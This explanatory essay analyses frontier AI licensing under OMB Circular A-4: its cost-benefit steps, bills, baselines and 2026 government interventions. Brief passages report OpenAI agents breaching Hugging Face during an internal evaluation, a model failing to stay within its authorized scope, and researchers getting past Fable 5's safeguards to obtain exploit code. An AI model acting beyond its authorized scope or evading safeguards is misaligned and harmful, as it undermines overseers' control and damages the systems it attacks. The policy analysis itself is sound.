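# Licensing frontier AI as the most stringent option in a Circular A-4 analysis

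## What Circular A-4 asks for and what a license is

Circular A-4 is guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on how federal agencies should analyze major regulations. Agencies following it compare the benefits and costs of the rule they prefer with those of the alternatives, including stricter ones. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, the strictest alternative short of an outright ban is a license, which would require developers to get government approval before training or releasing such a model. Supporters point to drugs, nuclear reactors and aircraft, which all need approval in advance. Opponents reply that a license would hold back useful products and protect the largest firms from new competitors. An analyst following the circular has to quantify both claims or explain why she cannot.

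### When an agency must do the analysis

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993 and which is still in force, requires agencies to send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit inside OMB, before publishing them. "Economically significant" rules also need a regulatory impact analysis, according to the Obama White House's questions and answers on the circular. *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*, a memo Graham wrote as head of OIRA, gives the threshold as an annual effect on the economy of $100 million. The Biden administration raised it to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump revoked that change on taking office in 2025.

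Only 98 of the 449 rules that OMB reviewed in 2025 were economically significant, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026). A rule licensing frontier models would almost certainly be economically significant too. OIRA may take up to 90 days to review such a rule, with one possible 30-day extension, according to JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation*. The 28-day track that OIRA opened in October 2025 is only for deregulatory actions.

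Until February 2025, independent commissions such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could issue rules without OIRA's review. Executive Order 14215 ended that exemption, so placing AI licensing in a new independent body would no longer avoid review. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) tells agencies to choose the approach that maximizes net benefits unless a statute requires otherwise. The order binds agencies but not Congress, so a statute could require a license whatever the analysis showed. The agency would then analyze the choices that the statute left open.

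### The steps of the analysis

The agency must first show that the rule is needed, usually by identifying a market failure, such as a harm that falls on people outside the transaction. For AI, the obvious candidate is an accident or misuse that does more damage than the developer could ever pay for, which leaves the developer with too little reason to prevent it. The agency must also explain why federal regulation would do better than the courts, the states or the market. OMB sets a heavier burden of proof for showing the need for controls on entry into a business, such as a license.

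The analyst next sets a baseline, the best estimate of what would happen without the proposed rule. The baseline is a forecast because firms, technology and other laws will keep changing whether or not the agency acts. The rule's effects are measured against this forecast, so an analyst who assumes that developers would otherwise do no safety testing will credit the license with far more benefit than one who assumes they would do a good deal.

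The agency then lists alternatives. OMB's advice in the 2003 circular is to analyze at least three options: the preferred one, a more stringent one that brings further benefits at a presumably higher cost, and a less stringent one that costs less and achieves less. This is how a license can enter the analysis of an agency that has no wish to adopt it. The agency ranks the options by stringency and reports, for each, the totals against the baseline and also the step up from the option just below:

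incremental net benefit = (extra benefit over the next less stringent option) − (extra cost over that option)

Total costs and benefits alone can mislead. A license might do much better than no rule, yet add more costs than benefits compared with a milder rule that provides most of the same benefit.

The agency states benefits and costs in dollars where possible. Where it can't, it gives physical quantities, and it describes the effects it can't quantify at all. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), which concerns oil and gas wells, follows the usual layout. It opens with a chapter that gives the baseline and summarizes benefits and costs, then profiles the industry with a financial model of its weakest wells, and then explains the method for estimating demand and supply.

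Under the 2003 text, the main totals cover citizens and residents of the United States, and the agency reports effects abroad separately. This reduces both the harms and the benefits of AI counted in the main totals, because a catastrophe would probably cross borders and much of the value of a new model goes to people abroad.

The 2003 circular has agencies discount future costs and benefits at two rates, 3% and 7% a year, and report results at both. The 3% rate approximates the rate at which people trade consumption now for consumption later, measured by the real return on long-term government debt. The 7% rate is an estimate of the average pre-tax return on private capital, for rules that mainly displace investment. It comes from the 1992 text of a companion document, Circular A-94, which *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored in April 2025. Averting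 a loss of $1 trillion thirty years from now is worth about $412 billion today at 3% and $131 billion at 7%. If the loss is ten years away, the figures are $744 billion and $508 billion. The choice of rate therefore matters much more to someone who expects AI catastrophes in the 2050s than to someone who expects them before 2030. OMB also allows a calculation at a lower positive rate for effects that reach future generations.

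Some benefits cannot be estimated, such as the probability that a license would prevent a disaster. For these, agencies can use break-even analysis under the circular, calculating how large the benefit must be for the rule to cover its cost. If a rule costs *C* dollars a year and the disaster would cost *L*, the rule must lower the yearly probability of disaster by at least *C/L*. For a hypothetical $10 trillion catastrophe, each $1 billion of yearly cost requires lowering that probability by one in ten thousand. Evidence or expert judgment is still needed to determine whether a license would lower it enough.

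How an agency treats uncertainty depends on the size of the rule. For smaller rules, it may vary its main assumptions one at a time and show how the result changes. Once a rule's annual economic effects reach $1 billion, OMB expects a formal quantitative analysis. The agency assigns probability distributions to the uncertain inputs, using data or structured questioning of experts, and reports the resulting spread of net benefits. A frontier AI license would very likely exceed the $1 billion threshold, so a single best guess with caveats would not be enough.

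### Which version applies

OMB issued the circular on September 17, 2003, and first revised it on November 9, 2023. The revision was to govern new proposals from March 2024 and most other final rules from January 1, 2025, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). It replaced the two discount rates with a default of 2%, at which the $1 trillion loss thirty years away is worth about $552 billion. It also gave agencies more room to count effects abroad. Both changes would have favored strict rules against distant or global harms.

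Executive Order 14192 (Federal Register, 2025) instructed the director of OMB to revoke the 2023 revision of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB did so in Memorandum M-25-15 on February 12, 2025, six weeks after the revision had begun to apply to those final rules.

The 2003 version appears to have remained in force through 2026. The White House list of OMB memoranda, current to late June 2026, contains no replacement. Evidence for the second half of the year is thinner. According to *Leiserson & Bryant* (Speck 2026), Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center were still arguing in November for an exemption from OIRA's cost-benefit mandate. This suggests that the mandate stands, but it doesn't show which version of the circular was in force. Pressure for another revision continues. Cordes, who was one of OMB's peer reviewers in 2023, made the case for updating the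 circular, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

### Ten rules out for each one in

Executive Order 14192 also requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, and savings from repealed rules must offset the new rule's costs. From fiscal year 2026, the director of OMB caps the total cost of each agency's new rules each year. These requirements do not take benefits into account, so a license that passed every test in Circular A-4 could still fail for lack of offsets. In *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, Clark (2025) told agencies that Executive Order 12866 remains the primary order on regulatory review and that they must still weigh both benefits and costs.

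In practice, agencies have issued very few new rules. OMB's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* lists 646 deregulatory actions and five significant regulatory actions in fiscal year 2025, with savings of $211.8 billion in present value. OMB assumes that costs continue forever and discounts them at 7%, so a rule that costs $1 billion a year counts as about $14.3 billion.

The choice of licensing agency would therefore matter. The Department of Energy's savings that year came to $2.3 billion in present value, or about $163 million a year, and a license could easily cost more than that. The Department of Commerce recorded nine deregulatory actions but no savings. A new AI commission would have no rules of its own to repeal, although the order leaves room for offsets from other agencies.

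The order exempts regulations "issued with respect to a military, national security, homeland security" or foreign affairs function, which seems to cover a rule against AI-assisted weapons development, but Clark's guidance is much narrower. The benefit-cost analysis must show that better national or homeland security is the rule's primary direct benefit. For a rule that binds the public, OIRA and the agency must also agree that it qualifies for the "good cause" exception in administrative law, which lets an agency skip public notice and comment where these would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. An ordinary licensing rule, drafted over many months with public comment, would probably fail this second condition, but an emergency rule issued in the weeks after a serious incident might meet it.

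Other routes look more promising. The director of OMB may exempt any specific regulation or approve in writing a rule that exceeds an agency's cap. A rule may also exceed the cap if the law requires it. Clark counts a rulemaking as required by statute only if Congress has set both an explicit requirement and an explicit timeframe, so legislators who want a license would be wise to include a deadline in the bill.

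### What makes a rule a license

A license is government permission without which a covered activity is illegal. Many weaker instruments also involve forms, fees and inspectors, and people often call them licensing. The difference is that under a license, the activity remains illegal if the agency does nothing.

| Instrument | Everyday example | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| License | A new driver may not drive alone until the state issues a driver's license | The activity stays illegal |
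| Registration | A drone owner enters her details on a federal website and receives a number | The activity goes ahead, because no official judges its merits |
| Notification | A firm tells the Food and Drug Administration 75 days before it sells a supplement with a new ingredient | The firm may sell once the period ends |
| Mandatory testing | A toy maker has an accepted laboratory test a toy and certifies that it meets the safety rules | The toy goes on sale once it passes |
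| Later recall | A carmaker certifies its own cars, and the safety regulator can order a recall for a defect | The car stays on the market |

A scheme should be classified by how it works, whatever the statute calls it. If a statute called for "approval" of AI models but treated an application as approved when the agency had not answered within 90 days, the scheme would be a notification requirement with a power to object. Conversely, a testing rule would work as a license if the law forbade release without a test and only a government laboratory could run it, because a backlog at the laboratory would keep models off the market.

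A frontier AI license can apply at two points. A training license permits a developer to begin a large training run, and a deployment license permits it to release a model to users. Either would apply only to covered models, those that meet the rule's tests of computing power, cost, revenue or capability. The next less stringent alternative, the testing-and-stop option, combines mandatory testing and reporting with a power to have a dangerous model halted. Under this option, release is legal unless the government acts to prevent it.

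Officials can make the same two mistakes under a licensing regime as under one that only lets them halt models. They may let through a model that goes on to cause serious harm (a false approval, if they licensed it), or hold back one that would have caused none (a false refusal). Which mistake an idle or overworked agency makes depends on the default, meaning what happens to a model when officials do nothing. If a licensing office loses half its staff, the rule becomes stricter though nobody has voted to tighten it, and developers and their customers wait longer. The same cut at an office that can only halt models weakens the rule and leaves the people a dangerous model would harm less protected.

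## Writing down the licensing option

An analyst needs specific terms to estimate what licensing would cost. Suppose developers apply for 12 licenses a year and each release adds $6 billion a year in value to US residents. These figures are hypothetical, and the later calculations use them too. If every release waits 21 days for a decision, residents lose about $4.1 billion a year (12 × $6 billion × 21/365). If every release waits 180 days, they lose about $35.5 billion. Suppose also that each year carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, an expected loss of $100 billion a year. The 21-day wait is then worth its cost if it removes a little over 4% of that risk, while the 180-day wait has to remove more than 35%.

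The idea of licensing frontier AI took roughly its present form in the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested "licensing the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI" as one of two main ways to enforce safety standards. The other was to let a supervisory authority find and punish violations. They left most of the licensing terms open, and warned both of stifling innovation and of moving too slowly. Later proposals have set out very different terms.

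### Which act the license bars

A rule can require a license for training, the developer's internal use of a model, or release. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, adds the data centers where training happens. In his example, Microsoft gets a license for its data centers, and OpenAI gets one to train a model there and applies again before offering the model to customers.

The analysis cannot credit a license that bars only release with preventing harm that happens earlier. Smith gives the example of a rival country stealing a model from a poorly secured computing cluster. Another example is the breach of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, by an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began in an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released,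 so a deployment license would not have applied. If the license also barred internal use, the analysis could count preventing some of these harms as a benefit. But the rule would have to exempt testing so that developers could gather evidence for their applications, and that exemption might have covered the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach.

If developers need a license to train a model, officials decide before the training run. A refusal at that stage can prevent every later harm from the model, including theft and internal accidents, and it saves the developer the high cost of the run. A refusal at release leaves the developer with a finished model that it can't sell. However, officials deciding on a training license have no model to test and must judge from plans, so they will probably approve more dangerous models and refuse more safe ones.

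Licensing data centers spreads the cost more widely. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the advocacy group ControlAI, proposes requiring a license for any center that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that speed, a center would need more than three years to finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for ControlAI's proposed training license. Many operators would therefore need a license even though they could not realistically train a covered model alone. In return, regulators would be more likely to notice a developer that trained without permission.

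### Which models it covers

The coverage test determines the number of applications, and so most of the cost. A dangerous model that falls outside the test adds nothing to the benefits.

The simplest test counts the arithmetic operations used in training. Two U.S. bills set the threshold at 10²⁶: the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. A developer can work out the count before it starts training. But as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, better data and new algorithms can produce a leading model with less computing power. Over time, a fixed threshold will probably miss a growing number of dangerous models, while cheaper chips bring more ordinary ones above it.

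A capability test is more closely tied to the danger. Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, a bill before the U.S. Senate (2026), covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. But a developer has to test its model to find out whether the law applies, and lawyers could argue for years over "could be modified". Anderljung and colleagues, who also defined frontier models by their capabilities, conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulation.

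Coverage can also depend on money. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Lieu and Moran, covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at market prices. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year, so a new firm with no revenue is exempt, however capable its model. The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion respectively. Such thresholds also spare small firms the cost of compliance.

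The analyst must forecast coverage for as long as the rule lasts, and that forecast depends on who can change the thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials may raise them but not lower them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require a joint resolution of Congress for a new definition. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security update the act's definitions every year.

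Updates can matter as much as new models because developers change their models often. If every change needed a new license, the 12 applications in the running example could become several dozen. ControlAI proposes automatic approval for applications of a model that are "substantially similar" to ones already licensed. The FRONTIER Act has a category of "substantial modification", which includes publishing a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model). Publishing weights deserves a new decision because the developer can't take them back.

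### What someone has to prove, and who

The standard of proof determines how many models the agency refuses. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, no one may release a covered model without joining a testing program at the Department of Energy and handing over code, training data or weights on request. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could still release a model that did badly. The benefits would therefore come from what officials and Congress learned.

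ControlAI's standard is far stricter. Applicants would submit plans for managing risk and for shutting systems down, and some capabilities would be forbidden, including improving or developing other AI systems. Read literally, that prohibition would cover an ordinary coding assistant in an AI laboratory. For models that can never qualify, the licensing requirement is a ban, and the analyst should count the permanent loss of their value as well as the cost of delay.

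Under the FRONTIER Act, private auditors licensed by the Department of Commerce would assess whether the expected benefits of a very large developer's models outweigh their catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. This is close to a benefit-cost test for each developer's models, but release would not depend on the result. If an agency used the same standard for licenses, a model worth $6 billion a year in the running example would pass as long as it added less than a 0.06% yearly chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe. Twelve models just under this limit would together add about 0.7% a year. An agency that considered only safety could hold the total risk lower, but it would also refuse some models whose benefits justified their risks.

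The burden of proof determines the outcome when the evidence is unclear, and there may be many such cases. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up AI development). An inconclusive test leads to refusal if the developer must prove safety, but to release if the government must prove danger. Suppose tests on four of the 12 models were inconclusive. Holding all four back for a year would cost residents $24 billion, more than a 90-day wait for all 12 (about $17.8 billion).

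Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would make it hard for the government to block a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting by Politico, the government could do so only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Under this test, the government would rarely block a harmless model, but it would also be unable to block some dangerous ones, especially if officials had good reason for suspicion but could not show that harm was imminent.

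### The clock and what happens when it runs out

In the running example, each day of waiting costs about $16 million per model. Warner's bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The cost of such a fixed period is probably below the $4.1 billion a year calculated above, because a developer that knows its length can use the time for its own final tests. A fixed access period is only a notification requirement unless release also depends on a favorable decision.

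What happens when the agency misses its deadline matters more than how long the deadline is. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require an evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office. But the office could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation wasn't finished in time. As Khan observes, the requirement would be only as strong as the office's capacity to keep up. Under a license, the same lack of capacity would delay releases, though some statutes let the applicant ask a court to order a decision. Agencies can also pause the deadline by calling an application incomplete, so the analyst should estimate the total time from first filing to decision.

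Part of a law can have the same default as a license even if the law doesn't require a license. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a firm has 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider a shutdown order. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails and the model stays off.

### Conditions, revocation and appeal

Officials who can attach conditions to a license have options between full release and none. They might allow a model with strong hacking skills to go only to vetted security firms, which keeps part of its value and removes part of its risk. Smith suggests conditions on security during training, repeated testing, and monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs after release. A deployment license can also affect training, because the agency can refuse a model whose developer trained it carelessly. But refusal comes too late if someone has already stolen the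 weights. The costs of conditions continue for as long as the model is in use, so the analyst must add them to the cost of the review.

Revocation lets the agency correct a false approval, but it works only while someone controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. Once the weights are public, thousands of people may have copies, and an order to the developer won't remove most of them. For such models, nearly all the benefit of regulation has to come from the decision before release. This is probably the best argument for requiring a license rather than relying on a power to halt models later, though it applies only to models whose weights become public.

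Switching off a widely used model could disrupt hospitals or utilities that may depend on it, which is why Homeland Security would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes rules under the AI Kill Switch Act. The department would also consider requiring firms to be able to switch to a backup system or an earlier version.

The appeals process determines how long a mistaken order to stop a model lasts. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order stopping a model for up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days of the order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days and need a new finding for each renewal. The federal district court in Washington, D.C. could overturn it, but filing suit would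 not suspend it. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to ask a judge in that court to halt the model rather than order the halt itself. This would prevent some mistaken halts, but a fast-moving cyberattack might be over before the judge ruled.

The analyst also needs to know the penalties, since she can't assume full compliance if breaking the rule is cheap. Fines under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill start at $1 million a day, and a company could earn many times that from a successful model. Under the FRONTIER Act, violating an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, with up to ten years in prison if the violation was willful. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, violating such an order would cost up to $20 million a day.

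### Which proposals are licenses

Two more proposals belong in the comparison. Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), they had published no text by mid-September 2026, and the extent of the power was still under discussion. Anthropic's framework of June 2026, as Khan describes it, borrows from aircraft certification and would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail their tests.

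| Proposal | Acts it reaches | Models covered | Who must show what | If officials do nothing | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Release, perhaps training | Models that could be dangerous, with computing power as a first test | Developer: it meets safety standards | The activity stays illegal | License, as one option |
| ControlAI | Training, large data centers, applications | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Developer: its risk and shutdown plans are adequate | Training stays illegal | License |
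| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Release | Above 10²⁶ operations | Developer: it has joined the testing program and supplied materials | Release is probably legal | Mandatory testing |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) | Release | Models with dangerous capabilities | Developer: it has registered and given access | Release is legal after 21 days | Notification |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Training, internal use, release | Above 10²⁶ operations | Commerce: the risk of catastrophe is imminent | All three stay legal | Power to stop |
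| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Continued operation | Over $100 million of computing and $500 million of revenue | Homeland Security: a serious incident has occurred | The model stays in use | Power to stop |
| Senate negotiators' draft, per Stan | Release | The most advanced models | Government: the model is unsafe | Release appears to be legal | Power to stop |
| Anthropic's June framework, per Khan | Release | Frontier models | Government: the model failed its tests | Depends on whether release must wait for a result | Power to stop, or a license if it must wait |
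| Anthropic's October draft, per CNA | Release and use | Frontier models | Commerce, before a judge: serious harm is imminent | Release is legal | Power to stop, through a court |

The only clear licenses in the table come from a white paper and an advocacy group. The bills mostly require developers to test and report, or let officials or a judge stop a model that is otherwise legal. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is the hardest to classify because it makes release illegal for developers that don't take part in testing but doesn't define when taking part is complete. If a developer had to wait for the Department of Energy to finish its tests, a backlog would make the bill work like a license. The department would also have to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements, to Congress within 360 days.

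Anthropic's two proposals differ more than the company suggests. A spokesperson told Reuters that the October draft represents the June framework, but a government has much more power if it can block a model for failing its tests than if it must convince a judge that catastrophe is imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the October draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

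At least one proposal is stricter than licensing. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. No developer could get permission during the pause, however safe its model.

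None of these bills appears to have become law by the end of November 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, and Lieu wanted it passed before the Congress ended on January 3. LegiScan's *US HB9925* records that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July, and the bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. On November 19, Trahan proposed changing it to preserve more protective state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not yet published new text. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill after its referral to committee in September 2025. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins will have to be reintroduced.

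### The two options to compare

No bill in the table contains a clear license, so the analyst has to write one. The terms below draw on the bills where possible. The milder option is mostly the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, plus Warner's 21 days of access before release.

| Term | Deployment license | Testing-and-stop option |
|---|---|---|
| Legal default | Release is illegal until the agency approves it | Release is legal unless the government halts it |
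| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations, from developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The same |
| Proof | The developer must show that the model is unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe | The developer must test and report; to halt the model, the agency must show that a catastrophe is an imminent risk |
| Clock | The agency aims to decide within 90 days of a complete application | The developer supplies results and access 21 days before release |
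| When time runs out | Release stays illegal | The developer may release the model |
| Conditions | The agency may require safeguards or limit who can use the model | The agency may restrict a model instead of halting it |
| After release | The agency may suspend or revoke the license on new evidence | Provisional halts last 45 days and final ones 90 days, renewable on new findings |
| Appeal | To a federal court, while release stays illegal | To an agency hearing and then a federal court, while the halt stays in force |

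A catastrophe, as defined in the FRONTIER Act, is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A substantial modification counts as a new model under both options, and the 12 applications a year include such modifications.

Both options cover the same models and require testing, and both let the government act after release. The license mainly adds the power to keep a model off the market without first showing that it is dangerous. If the license also covered more models, the analyst could not tell how much of its extra benefit came from this power and how much from wider coverage. The agency faces no consequence for missing the 90-day target, so the cost estimate should use the time that reviews would actually take, given the agency's staff.

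A training license would differ from this deployment license mainly in timing. The developer would need permission before starting the run, so the agency could prevent theft or misuse of a model that the developer never meant to release. But the agency would have to rely on the developer's plans and on forecasts of the model's capabilities. The cost of delay would also differ, because computing capacity reserved for the run would stand idle or go to less valuable work. An agency that wanted both checks would have to review many models twice. The analyst should therefore estimate the costs of a training license as a separate, stricter option and not add its benefits to those of the deployment license.

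## Choosing the baseline

The baseline determines how much delay and how much safety an analyst can attribute to a license. Suppose the agency takes the full 90 days of its target to decide each of the 12 applications in the running example. If developers would otherwise have released those models at once, the license delays each one by 90 days. If officials would have held each model for 60 days anyway, through requests and private letters, the license adds only 30 days. Likewise, if officials would already have stopped half of the dangerous releases that a license would stop, the analyst can credit the license with only the other half.

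This makes it easy to bias the result. A supporter of licensing might estimate the benefits by assuming that nobody would test models without a license, but estimate the costs by assuming that the government would hold up releases anyway. Licensing would then appear to add a lot of safety at little cost. An opponent could assume the reverse. To guard against this, the 2003 circular has agencies measure benefits and costs against the same baseline. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice among them would significantly change the estimates, the circular says the agency should consider reporting results against each, and should discuss how reasonable and how uncertain each one is. Frontier AI is a clear case for using several baselines, because federal practice since June 2026 has differed a good deal from the written law.

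### The rules already in place

The main federal document is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and assigned the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are "covered frontier models". That category depends on hacking ability alone, so it may leave out many models that the licensing option covers. Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.

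The 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose, and the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft of the order asked for up to 90 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Developers who stay out face no penalty, but *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) warns that they might find it harder to win government contracts. It suggests that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. If a developer would allow for those days even without a license, the analyst can't count them as a cost of the license.

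The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This only stops officials from using the order's section on frontier models as authority for a license. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export controls.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The law firm Ropes & Gray had already noted that, with classified criteria, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. The secrecy also complicates regulatory analysis, because the public can't check a baseline that depends on an unpublished document.

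On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves. The accord has no legal force, so it belongs in the baseline only to the extent that the analyst expects it to change what the companies do.

State laws do bind developers. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has a frontier AI law as well. The California and New York laws deal mainly with publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents, and neither makes a developer wait for the state's approval. They therefore reduce the safety benefit that a license can claim but hardly affect the delay. Congress could still override them. Anthropic's draft bill would displace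 some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

### What developers hold back on their own

Developers sometimes delay releasing a model without a government request. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and gave access to only a handful of organizations, because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release. It released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If Anthropic had applied for a license in April, a 90-day review would have ended only a few weeks after the June 9 launch. But Anthropic was still building the safeguards during that time, and an agency might have refused to start its review without them.

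OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. While OpenAI was holding that model back, a licensing requirement would have added no delay, and an analysis could not count the model's absence from the market as a benefit of licensing.

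It is hard to forecast how long such restraint will last. A developer can end its own pause at any time, and may do so sooner if a competitor is about to release something better. The analyst should therefore rely on how long developers have actually waited rather than on their promises.

### The export controls of June 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. An analyst can't count this kind of testing as a benefit of licensing, since it took place without a license.

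Amazon researchers then found a way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, even an Anthropic employee in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Commerce had regularly used such private letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive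 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, summarizes the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that export controls were a reluctant last resort. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, the government took a model away from users to prevent a harm that other models already made possible. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

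On June 26, Commerce allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on Fable on June 30, and users regained access on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The extra flagging is a part of the cost that continued after the controls ended, as the cost of a license condition would.

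### OpenAI's limited preview

The government treated OpenAI's next model differently. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a launch in advance. OpenAI complied the next day.

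About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 at first, each with the government's approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected such tight limits. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default" and called it a short-term step toward a broad release.

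That release came on July 9, after more testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and more meetings with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the company originally planned open access for June 26. The request therefore delayed access for most users by 13 days. The earlier month of government previews may not have added any delay, if OpenAI would have spent that time preparing the model anyway.

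### Whether this is already a license

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now runs a de facto licensing system. It concedes that no single step created this system, but says the steps together let the president decide what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets access. The export controls made a voluntary framework compulsory, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank also worries that a president could secretly favor his allies' companies or demand changes to models' outputs.

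Testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, supports part of this argument. He told a House committee in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to use if they don't follow the order's pathway, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and said none was required.

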